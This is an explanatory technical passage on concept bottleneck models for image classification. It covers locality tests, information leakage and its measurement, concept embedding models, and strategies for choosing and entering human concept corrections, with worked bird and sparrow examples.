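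A beak detector named "striped chest" fails both parts of this test. A detector that uses both the stripes and the beak fails only the second part. Neither failure need cause errors as long as stripes and short beaks occur together. Errors can arise when a bird has one without the other, as in an unfamiliar species. They can also arise when a person looks at the chest and enters a value for it, because the label predictor uses that value as evidence about the beak.

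### Which part of the image a score depends on

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps for the concept scores of bird models. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the mapping methods they tried highlighted the leg. Joint and independent training gave similar results, so the task loss can't be the only cause of the mismatch. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used another mapping method and found that the bird's eye often mattered for unrelated concepts. It concluded that the models don't need to see a part of the bird to make a prediction about it, such as the length of its bill.

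Saliency maps are unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept scores. Changing the image and seeing how the score responds is a more direct test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) uses this test. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels sufficient to judge the concept, such as the throat for "white throat". A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its score.

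One of their tests covers the region of some other concept with a uniform patch. Covering the tail should not move the score for "white throat", whereas covering the throat should. A harsher test searches for the most damaging change outside the region, and records

max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, over all images x′ that match x inside the region of concept j.

The result is near 0 if the predictor uses only the throat, and near 1 if some pattern elsewhere in the picture can flip the score. Images found this way may not look like real photographs. Another test therefore compares x only with real images that have the same concept label, and takes the largest difference in score. That number is hard to interpret because a single confidently wrong score anywhere in the dataset pushes it towards 1, whatever caused the mistake.

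Raman and colleagues found that many concept-based models used in practice fail to respect locality, some even on datasets without misleading correlations. They say this happens because concept predictors can't always distinguish one concept from another.

A model may score a bird's chest stripes more accurately if it also uses evidence from other parts of the image, much as a birdwatcher who sees only the back of a familiar species can say what its chest looks like. But Raman and colleagues argue that such a score no longer explains anything about the chest and becomes sensitive to irrelevant changes in the image. The birdwatcher can also explain that the chest is hidden but the species has stripes, while a concept score of 0.9 looks the same whether it is based on visible stripes or inferred from the tail.

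### What species-level labels teach a model

The bird dataset labels concepts by species, which trains the model to infer a concept from other parts of the bird. When a photo shows a bird from a striped species only from behind, the label for "striped chest" is still 1, so a low score increases the concept loss. Because the chest isn't visible, the model learns to predict the label from features of the back, tail and head that identify the species.

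One can work out where this leads. Because the species fixes every label, the score that minimises the expected concept loss is

g_j(x) = Σ_s P(s | x) · c_sj

where P(s | x) is the probability of species s given the image, and c_sj is the label of species s for concept j. If the view from behind suggests a striped species with probability 0.7, a plain one with 0.2 and another striped one with 0.1, the best score for "striped chest" is 0.8. It is the probability that the bird belongs to a species with striped chests. Visible stripes affect it only as far as they help to identify the species.

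This affects corrections. A young bird without stripes can get a high score for stripes because the rest of it looks like its species. A person who truthfully reports a plain chest then contradicts the labels the label predictor learned from. Also, if the concept predictor in effect mistakes the bird for another species, it tends to be wrong about every feature that differs between the two species. Correcting one of these scores leaves the others pointing to the wrong species.

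### Concepts that fit together unexpectedly

People also expect concepts to relate to one another in particular ways. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. Without the concept of depth, the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

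To look for such cases in a model, they compare the directions of two named concepts in its internal space with the direction of an unnamed feature that a sparse autoencoder found. The three are "frustrated" if the similarity between the named concepts has a different sign from the product of their similarities to the unnamed feature. In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so their similarity is negative. Both shrink with depth, so each has a negative similarity to it, and the product of those similarities is positive.

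The comparison gives more weight to directions that affect the answer. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round world, the weighted measure was higher in the round world (p = 0.005), while an unweighted version did not reliably distinguish the two (p = 0.12). The researchers also report finding frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model's other concepts related to one another. A high value therefore suggests that the vocabulary is missing a concept, but someone still has to work out what it is.

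### How a score can carry extra information

A score can respond to the right feature and still contain more than its name suggests. Suppose sparrows A and B both have white throats. The concept predictor gives "white throat" a score of 0.7 for birds of species A and 0.95 for birds of species B. The label predictor uses the difference:

log-odds of B against A = 20 × (score − 0.85)

At a concept score of 0.7, the log-odds of B are −3, so the probability of B is 0.05 and the model answers A. At a score of 0.95, the log-odds are 2, so the probability of B is 0.88 and the model answers B. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "present", and the model has perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy.

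Suppose the model has correctly classified a sparrow as species A. A person sees that its throat is plainly white and raises the score from 0.7 to 1. The log-odds become 3, and the model now answers B with a probability of 0.95. The person was right about the throat, but the correction made the model's answer wrong. The model will answer B for any bird whose score the person sets to 1.

This is leakage, and joint training can easily produce it. When a concept is present, a score of 0.7 gives a concept loss of 0.36, compared with 0.05 for a score of 0.95. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 for birds, so the difference adds only 0.003 to the total loss. The total loss still falls if using the lower score to tell two species apart reduces the classification loss by more than that.

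Leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in a 2021 experiment with handwritten digits, described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). The model had to classify digits as odd or even using only two concepts, each about one particular digit. For the other eight digits, the true value of both concepts is 0, which doesn't distinguish odd from even. Soft scores still vary among those eight because some shapes resemble the named digits more than others do. The label predictor can learn from these small differences, and the model did better than its concepts should have allowed.

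Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether concept scores carry extra information by training models on knee X-rays with just one of the ten concepts. For reference, they also predicted the grade from that concept's true value, with errors from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten. A score that carried only its own concept could not predict the grade better than the concept's true value does, so the jointly trained scores carried other information too. Sequential models stayed much closer to the reference, with errors from 0.56 to 0.76.

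### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage through mutual information. The mutual information I(a, b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the uncertainty about b to begin with. Their concepts-task leakage score compares what the predicted score ĉ_i reveals about the label y with what the true concept c_i reveals:

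CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

In the two-sparrow example, the true concept is always "present" and gives no information about the species, so I(c_i, y) is 0. The predicted score fully determines the species, so I(ĉ_i, y) equals H(y), and the leakage score is 1, the maximum. If the predicted score gives less information about the species than the true concept does, the formula returns 0, because the problem is then poor concept learning rather than leakage.

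The interconcept leakage score measures how much more two predicted scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

The scores for two concepts, say chest and throat, can rise and fall together although the features themselves vary independently. This can help a model that works alone, because one score can make up for an error in another. For a person reading the scores, it means that a score partly reflects a feature other than the one it is named after.

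To test whether the leakage scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true values from the start. The shortfall shows how far the model's label predictor depended on something other than the concepts. On pictures of simple 3D objects, they trained two models with different weights on the concept loss. Both models had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. After the replacement, one matched the predictor trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. Both leakage scores indicated this dependence, which was not visible in the ordinary accuracy figures.

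Across eight sets of models, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, with birds at 0.72. For interconcept leakage, the range was 0.41 to 0.86. A correlation of 0.49 means that the leakage score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall, so for skin lesions it predicts the effect of corrections rather loosely. The shortfall is also an imperfect measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues note that a large shortfall proves leakage, but that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

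They also examined what causes leakage. A low weight on the concept loss increased it, as expected. Raising the weight never removed it completely, and training often failed at very high weights. Logits leaked more than probabilities because an unbounded number can carry more extra information. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The remaining cause is a label predictor too simple for the task. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum can't express, training tends to build the combination into the concept scores. This happened in seven of nine comparisons. Designers choose weighted sums because people can read them, but that choice can make the concept scores harder to interpret.

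### Models in which the names make no difference

In many models built on vision-language embeddings, the concepts can be mathematically redundant. If e is the image embedding, a linear concept predictor computes the scores W_c e, and a linear label predictor then computes W_f W_c e. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. It explains how their models could get high accuracy with random strings as concepts, and they got similar results with terms from Roman law.

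Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, a and b, and the best way to recognise a cat is to compute 3a + b. Two meaningless concepts might have the scores u = a + b and v = a − b. The label predictor can then recover 3a + b by computing 2u + v. The model recognises cats as well as it would from a and b directly, and its display attributes each decision to u and v under whatever names the designer gave them.

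When a model has fewer concepts than its embedding has dimensions, some information is lost, so the choice of concepts matters. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, cite earlier studies in which random concepts preserved accuracy once there were nearly as many of them as embedding dimensions. They describe how a model might use "doors" and "body paint" to help identify cats. Their remedy is a decision tree in which each branching point has its own small set of concepts, so concepts for vehicles have little influence on a choice between kinds of animal. They report that this tree matches the accuracy of a single large bottleneck with the same total number of concepts.

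Tapli and colleagues instead add a nonlinear step to the concept predictor that sets negative intermediate values to zero, so the two matrices no longer merge into one. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it can't be enough to stop leakage, because Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in the concept predictors of 2020, which were deep nonlinear networks.

### Removing the extra information

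The simplest remedy is to round the scores. If 0.7 and 0.95 both become 1, the label predictor can't use the difference between them. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed hard scores for this purpose in 2022. When the label predictor also learns from true concept values, as in independent training, it can't learn to use patterns in the concept predictor's output. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models.

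Rounding also removes information that a person would want to keep. A doubtful 0.55 becomes the same as a confident 0.99. And if a separate classifier predicts each concept, the hard scores may form combinations that rarely occur, such as a red wing on an otherwise blue bird. Havasi and colleagues therefore also proposed an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier ones into account:

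P(c_1, …, c_k | x) = P(c_1 | x) · P(c_2 | c_1, x) · … · P(c_k | c_1, …, c_{k−1}, x)

This lets the prediction use real relationships between concepts without encoding them in the decimals of a soft score. But rounding the scores doesn't ensure that each one depends on the relevant part of the image. A hard 1 for "striped chest" can still come from the shape of the beak.

Almudévar and colleagues address the problem earlier, in the internal value z_j from which the model computes each concept score. Ordinary training requires z_j to contain information about the concept but allows it to contain other information too. They therefore add a penalty, weighted by γ, on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that z_j holds about the image beyond the concept. In practice, the penalty for a yes-or-no concept pulls z_j towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Both sparrows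 with white throats would then get nearly the same value.

To measure the effect, they left some informative attributes out of the concept list and checked how much information the internal values still contained about those attributes. The table gives this as the percentage of uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the internal values remove, beyond what the listed concepts already explain. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, and the task was to name the object's shape.

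| Model | MPI3D: information on withheld attributes | MPI3D: task accuracy | Birds: information on withheld attributes | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive, hard scores | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Information penalty, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Information penalty, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
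| Information penalty, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The MPI3D columns show how misleading a CBM can be. All the models got every concept right, and the ordinary CBM also got nearly every answer right. But the models with hard scores or a strong penalty show that the concepts alone supported only about 25% accuracy, and the rest of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from leakage. The autoregressive model's scores held as much extra information as the ordinary model's before rounding, but its label predictor received only the rounded scores.

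The results on birds are much less clear, because the differences in leaked information are about as large as the margins of error. A low penalty did not reduce accuracy, but a high one lowered task accuracy by about four percentage points and concept accuracy by about half a point.

The ordinary CBM also retained information irrelevant to the task. On another set of generated pictures, its internal values removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. The penalty eliminated this leakage even at its lowest setting. So leakage is partly a by-product of how networks process images, and that part can be removed without hurting performance on the task.

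### Incomplete vocabularies and side channels

The difficulty arises when the task needs information that the concepts don't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of classifying reptiles without a concept for scales. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts, such as tumour grade, describe the tissue sample, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A jointly trained model may encode clues about the spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

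A side channel gives this information a separate path to the label predictor, which computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ contains the concept scores and ψ(x) is a further set of unnamed numbers. The scores no longer have to encode the extra information, so in principle they can keep their meaning. But if ψ(x) is enough to identify the bird, training can leave the concepts with almost no weight, and the user sees a list of accurate concepts that hardly affect the answer.

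Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concepts hardly responded when he replaced the concept scores with correct values. An independently trained model without the unnamed numbers responded well but named only 48% of the birds correctly.

### How concept embedding models work

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept more room instead of adding a separate channel. For every image and every concept i, the network produces two vectors, ĉ_i⁺ for "present" and ĉ_i⁻ for "absent", and a probability p_i that the concept is present. It then mixes the vectors:

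ĉ_i = p_i ĉ_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) ĉ_i⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. To correct a concept, the person sets p_i to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

In a simple example, each vector has two numbers. The first represents the throat and the second distinguishes the species. For a sparrow of species A, the network produces (2, 1) for "white throat present" and (−2, 1) for "absent". For species B, the vectors are (2, −1) and (−2, −1). If the predicted probability of a white throat is 0.8 for the sparrow of species A, the mixture is (1.2, 1). When a person confirms the white throat, the mixture becomes (2, 1). The second number stays 1, so the correction does not change the predicted species from A to B, which is what happened with the single leaky score.

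This design keeps the models accurate when concepts are missing. On CUB, task accuracy barely changed when the designers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers depend mainly on the unnamed content of the vectors. In their own experiments, models whose vectors contained more information about the label had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy made little difference. Increasing the weight on the concept loss helps in ordinary CBMs, but it did not have the same benefit here. The probabilities became cleaner, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts.

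Training also includes random corrections, so that the model learns to respond to them. Parisini and colleagues found that this can cause what they call alignment leakage. During a correction, the label predictor always receives the vector that matches the truth, so the network can improve its results by putting more information about the answer into that vector than into the other one. A correction then helps partly because it selects the vector with more information about the answer, and not because the model has learned what a white throat implies. They found this on a bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on three other datasets, including one of skin lesions. They conclude that concept embedding models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

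### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees. He argues that concept vocabularies are normally incomplete, because nobody can list in advance every feature a task will need, let alone label it. A model without leakage will then be less accurate, and people who have to choose tend to prefer accuracy to interpretability. He also objects that researchers call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the word, so the claim can't be refuted.

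He proposes to call leakage benign when the concept representation separates into a part that a correction changes and a remainder R that it leaves alone. The first part must carry what the concept itself reveals about the label Y. R must hold everything the image X reveals about the label beyond the concepts C, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). For example, in the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), the first number represents the throat and the second represents everything else.

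To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers given when every concept score is replaced with its true value. The label predictor learns to rely on the concepts where they are informative and on the remainder where they are not. Trained with this loss, the hybrid model that had ignored corrections responded to them. It identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for the independent model, and its concept predictions were about as good (a ROC-AUC of 0.937 against 0.939).

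He then compared the label predictors of the two models by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

These results show that leakage doesn't necessarily make a model unresponsive to corrections. They are weaker evidence that the model is as understandable as one without leakage. A list of the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of 500 unnamed inputs. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the birds that the independent model got wrong, and the displayed concepts probably don't fully explain those answers. ROC-AUC doesn't resolve the question either, because Parisini and colleagues found it too coarse to detect leakage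 in complex models.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any explanation is partial when the vocabulary is incomplete, so one may as well choose the more accurate model. But a person can recompute the independent model's answer from the displayed scores, because its label predictor uses nothing else, even though its concepts poorly describe what makes a bird a particular species. That isn't possible with the hybrid. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that if the concepts don't suffice and no further labels are available, the task does not suit a concept-based model. That seems right for a doctor who has to justify a treatment. For someone sorting holiday photographs of birds, 73% accuracy with a partial explanation is probably the better choice.

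The defence also has a limit. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and his colleagues reported that leaked information can spoil corrections when an input differs from the training data, an effect they named leakage poisoning. A photograph from a faulty camera, for example, might produce the vector (2, 9) for a white throat instead of (2, 1). Setting the concept to "present" selects this vector but leaves the 9 unchanged, and that value did not occur in the label predictor's training data. The person may correct every concept and still get a wrong answer. An independently trained model with hard scores would receive only the corrected values, so the damage to the photograph could no longer affect its answer.

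## Correcting a concept during a decision

Correcting a concept requires choosing a number to replace the model's score and deciding which concept to check first. Both choices affect how much the model's answer improves. Almost all the evidence about them comes from simulated interventions, which take corrections from stored labels instead of a person. These labels are available for every concept, even one that describes a part of a bird that the photograph doesn't show.

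### Which number to enter

A user can correct a concept by entering 0 or 1 if the label predictor takes hard scores or was trained on true concept values. For label predictors that take logits as input, Koh and colleagues instead entered the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores. This convention can fail without the user noticing.

Suppose the 95th percentile for "white throat" is a logit of 2.94, a probability of 0.95, and the model returns a logit of 3.5 for one very clear photograph. If a person confirms that the throat is white, replacing the model's logit with the 95th percentile lowers it to 2.94. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues point out this problem in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and require that a correction never make the true value less likely.

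Rare concepts cause another difficulty. The cleaned bird data keep any concept found in at least ten of the 200 species (5%). For a concept found in only ten, the 95th percentile falls roughly at the boundary between the scores of birds with the feature and those of birds without it. The value entered for "present" may then be a score that does not clearly indicate the feature.

Almudévar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that ordinary training does not determine what logit value corresponds to "present", because the logit may also carry other information about the image. Their information penalty supplies values of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".

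A designer can also avoid the problem by giving the label predictor probabilities instead of logits. When Koh and colleagues did this with their joint bird model, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but simulated corrections worked better.

### Correcting related concepts together

If a person sets "red wing" to 1 while "black wing" stays at 0.9, the label predictor receives a combination that may fit no species. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected each of the 28 groups of concepts as a whole. They assumed that a person reports the wing's colour once, and that this answer sets every wing-colour concept.

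When the wing is out of sight, Koh and colleagues set the concepts in the group to 0. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this using only bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its initial level as they "corrected" more concepts. A black tern with its wings hidden still belongs to a species with black wings, but a 0 for "black wing" counts as evidence against that species. Leaving the model's score unchanged is safer when nobody can see the feature.

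### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used held-out data to measure how much correcting each concept alone improved the predicted grade. They then corrected the concepts in order from most to least helpful, using the same order for every patient. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrected values mostly came from a single radiologist's reading, while two radiologists read the grade and a third settled certain disagreements. The simulation was therefore fairly close to one radiologist helping the model match a more careful assessment.

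In an experiment on birds, researchers corrected groups of concepts in random order and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. Shin and colleagues found that simulated corrections of all the concepts reduced the species classification error to 0%.

The score is perfect because every picture of a species has the same concept labels. After 112 simulated answers, the label predictor has the species' complete description, regardless of what the picture shows. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason and because they assumed that people make no mistakes.

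Shin and colleagues also ran the experiment with the original annotations of each photograph. Simulated corrections raised the error, whether the researchers chose the concepts at random or by the model's uncertainty. Even when each correction fixed the model's largest remaining mistake, the error began to rise after about ten concepts. Noise in the original annotations probably explains part of this, but some birds do differ from their species' description. A few of the black terns have white underparts, and the model trained on majority labels tended to name them correctly only if it scored their underparts as black.

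Shin and colleagues also tested concept bottleneck models on skin disease, using 22 of the SkinCon concepts to tell benign from malignant cases. They averaged the error rates of the two classes, so guessing would give an error of 50%. After simulated corrections of every concept, the error was still around 29%. The 22 concepts apparently don't contain enough information for the diagnosis, and a person can't make up for that by correcting them.

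### How training changes the effect of a correction

The same correction can affect one model's prediction much more than another's. In the invented sparrow model, "striped chest" has a weight of 2.0, so raising its score from 0.1 to 1 adds 1.8 to the log-odds of species A. If sequential training has reduced that weight to 0.8 because the model often misses stripes, the same correction adds only 0.72.

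The simulated results fit this explanation. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two on the knee task, but it had the lowest error once Koh and colleagues had corrected all ten concepts. Corrections on the bird task were also most effective with independent training, both in their experiments and in those of Shin and colleagues. On the skin disease task, simulated corrections increased the error of the sequential and joint models.

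Joint training can also remove the benefit of correcting concepts on knee X-rays. When Koh and colleagues lowered the weight on the concept loss from 1 to 0.01, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. This would be expected if the scores contained leaked information that the replacement erased.

Koh and colleagues also found that simulated corrections of knee concepts helped less when the label predictor was a weighted sum than when it was a small three-layer network. They could not explain why, since the two versions had been about equally accurate before any correction. Perhaps the grade depends on combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't represent, and this limitation matters little until the concept values are accurate.

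### Which concept to ask about first

A person who has time to check only five concepts should check ones the model may have wrong. Shin and colleagues compared six rules for choosing which concept to check next. In the formulas below, ĉ_i is the model's score for concept i, ŷ is its current probabilities for the answers, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the probabilities it would give if concept i were 0 or 1. H is entropy, and D(p ‖ q) measures how far the distribution p is from q.

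- **Random order** serves as the baseline.
- **Uncertainty** picks the concept with the highest entropy H(ĉ_i), which is the one whose score is closest to 0.5.
- **Contribution** picks the concept that currently counts most in the answer. With a weighted sum, this is the largest absolute value of score times weight, added up over the classes.
- **Expected change** picks the concept whose correction should move the answer furthest: (1 − ĉ_i) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).
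- **Expected gain in certainty** picks the concept whose correction should reduce the uncertainty about the answer most: H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉ_i) H(ŷ₀) − ĉ_i H(ŷ₁).
- **Actual error** picks the concept with the largest difference between the score and the true value. It requires knowing the truth, so it only shows how well a rule could do.

For the sparrow, the model gave scores of 0.1 for stripes, 0.8 for a white throat and 0.3 for a crest. The bird belongs to species A and actually has stripes and a white throat but no crest. The rules rate the three concepts as follows, with the highest value in each row in bold.

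| Rule | Striped chest | White throat | Crested head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.33 | 0.50 | **0.61** |
| Contribution | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.45 |
| Expected change | 0.038 | 0.017 | **0.048** |
| Expected gain in certainty | 0.039 | 0.014 | **0.041** |
| Actual error | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The uncertainty rule selects the crest as the first question. When the person answers that there is none, the log-odds rise to zero, a tie. The rule selects the throat next, and the person's answer raises the probability of species A to 0.55. The model now predicts the right species, but nobody has noticed that it missed the stripes. Correcting the stripes alone would have raised the probability to 0.79, but the rule leaves them until last because the model was confident that there were none.

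Mistakes of this kind are evidently not common enough to make the rule useless. In simulated interventions on birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts to halve the species error when they went in random order, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain first. When each question covered a whole group of concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Asking about groups is closer to how a person would work, and there the rule saves four questions instead of 31.

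No rule was best in every setting. Expected change did best on skin disease, but its advantage over random order was smaller there than on birds. Expected gain in certainty did worse than random order on birds when the model was trained sequentially or jointly. The actual-error rule did exceptionally well on all the datasets, so a better way of guessing where the model is wrong could further reduce the number of questions needed.

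Shin and colleagues used artificial data to find out when corrections are worthwhile. Two simulated corrections halved the error when inputs were moderately noisy, but it took 17 to halve it when they were extremely noisy. When they hid half of the relevant concepts from the model, an error of around 13% remained after they had corrected all the other concepts.

Computing time is no reason to prefer a simpler rule to expected change. For 112 concepts, expected change requires 226 runs of the label predictor, which take about 7 milliseconds in total at about 0.03 milliseconds each. A person needed about 0.7 seconds per concept, based on the annotation times in the bird data. When a person has a batch of images to check, it also helps to ask more questions about the difficult ones. In the simulations, dividing a fixed total of questions across the batch in this way generally did at least as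 well as asking the same number about every image.

### Taking the cost of a question into account

Some questions are harder to answer than others. Almost anyone can spot a support device such as a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, but other findings take a radiologist. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a rule called CooP, for "Cooperative Prediction", that includes this cost:

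score_i = α U_i + β E_i − γ q_i

Here U_i is the model's uncertainty about the concept, E_i is the expected effect on the answer, and q_i is the cost of asking. The designer tunes the weights α, β and γ on held-out data. The program recalculates the scores after each reply and stops when the budget runs out.

The effect E_i concerns the answer a that the model currently prefers. It is the absolute difference between the average probability of a after asking and its probability now:

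E_i = |(1 − ĉ_i) P(a | c_i = 0) + ĉ_i P(a | c_i = 1) − P(a)|

For the sparrow, the model gives species B a probability of 0.61. If the person reported stripes, the probability would fall to 0.21. If they reported a plain chest, it would rise to 0.66. Weighted by the score of 0.1, the two outcomes average 0.61, so E is about 0.001. Effects in opposite directions cancel out because the formula averages them before taking the absolute value. The expected-change rule of Shin and colleagues avoids this by measuring the size of each change before averaging.

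Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP with simulated answers on birds, knees and chest X-rays. A fixed question order chosen on held-out data beat a random order, and CooP beat the fixed order. In the abstract, they claim gains of 5 to 10% over competitive methods after five questions, but in the results section they claim 20 to 25% over any fixed order, and these figures are hard to reconcile. On knees, a policy trained by reinforcement learning did slightly better than CooP after the first few questions. An order chosen with knowledge of the right answer was noticeably better than every practical method.

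Chauhan and colleagues consulted medical experts and assigned each of the 13 chest X-ray concepts a cost of 1, 3 or 10. CooP reached a given performance at lower total cost when it took these costs into account. They ran no experiments with people, and one of their examples suggests that answers would be harder to get from people. For a photograph of a bird with closed wings, the fixed order selected the shape of the bill, which is easy to see, while CooP selected the wing shape and the colour under the tail, which was in shadow. A stored label can supply these answers, but a person looking at the photograph probably can't unless they already know the species. Uncertainty rules tend to select such concepts, because a feature that the model can't make out is often unclear to people too. The cost of a concept should therefore include how hard it is to see.

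### How one correction can update others

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to use each answer to update related concepts. When someone reports that a warbler is mainly yellow, an ordinary CBM leaves the score for "yellow crown" unchanged, although yellow birds often have yellow crowns. The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues updates that score too.

For each image, the concept predictor returns a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the logits vary together. Together these define a normal distribution over all the logits. Let S be the set of corrected concepts, R the rest, μ the means, Σ the covariances, and η′_S the logits entered for the corrected concepts. The remaining logits then have the conditional distribution

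mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

In an example with two concepts, "mainly yellow" has a mean logit of −0.5 and "yellow crown" has a mean of −0.2. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. When the person confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, the model enters the 95th-percentile logit of 2.94. This is 3.44 above the mean, so the mean logit for "yellow crown" rises by 0.8 × 3.44 = 2.75, from −0.2 to 2.55. The probability of a yellow crown increases from 0.45 to 0.93, although the person said nothing about the crown, and the variance of its logit falls from 1 to 0.36.

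The size of that jump depends on the number entered. If the model had predicted a logit of 3.5 for "mainly yellow", confirming it with 2.94 would have made a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the number separately for each image. The method takes the value that makes the person's answer most likely, provided it lies on the correct side of the model's prediction and within a region that contains 99% of the distribution. For a single concept with a variance of 1, the largest permitted shift is about 2.58. In the example, the logit for "mainly yellow" would become 2.08, and the logit for a yellow crown would rise to 1.86, giving a probability of 0.87. The chosen number only determines how far the other concepts move. For the corrected concept, the label predictor still receives a plain 1 or 0.

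The stochastic model's concept accuracy rose much faster with each correction than that of the other models tested, in simulated interventions on bird images, everyday images with concepts labelled by CLIP, and artificial data. Its task accuracy also improved more, especially after only a few corrections. Before any correction, it named 69.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary CBM with hard scores, so modelling the dependencies did not reduce its accuracy.

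The update can be wrong for a particular bird. A male American goldfinch is yellow with a black cap, so a correct answer about its body could worsen the score for its crown. The covariance matrix depends on the image, which may prevent some of these mistakes. The matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to nearly 400,000 for 892, the largest set that Vandenhirtz and colleagues tried.

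*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes two alternatives to the normal distribution. One is the autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one after another. In experiments by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, it took 15 times as long as the stochastic model to make predictions, and matched or beat that model only after simulated corrections to most concepts. The other is a separate network trained to update all the concepts after one is corrected.

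### Training a model to expect help

Concept embedding models learn to respond to corrections by receiving random ones in training, usually to a quarter of the concepts at a time. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues left this step out to compare all models fairly, simulated corrections had less effect on the embedding model.

In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023) replace these random corrections with a learned sequence. Their model, IntCEM, includes a policy that selects the next concept to correct. During training, the policy chooses several concepts in turn, and the dataset's labels supply the corrections. The task loss measures the error of the answer before and after the sequence, and gives more weight to the error afterwards:

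[L_Y(before) + γ^T L_Y(after)] / (1 + γ^T)

T is the number of corrections and γ is at least 1. With γ = 1.1 and T = 5, a mistake after the corrections counts about 1.6 times as much as one before them. Training also rewards the policy for selecting the concept whose correction would most increase the probability of the right answer. When the model is in use, the policy can suggest which concept the person should check. IntCEM gained more from simulated corrections than earlier concept-based models did, though it was trained with the same kind of error-free corrections used in the tests.

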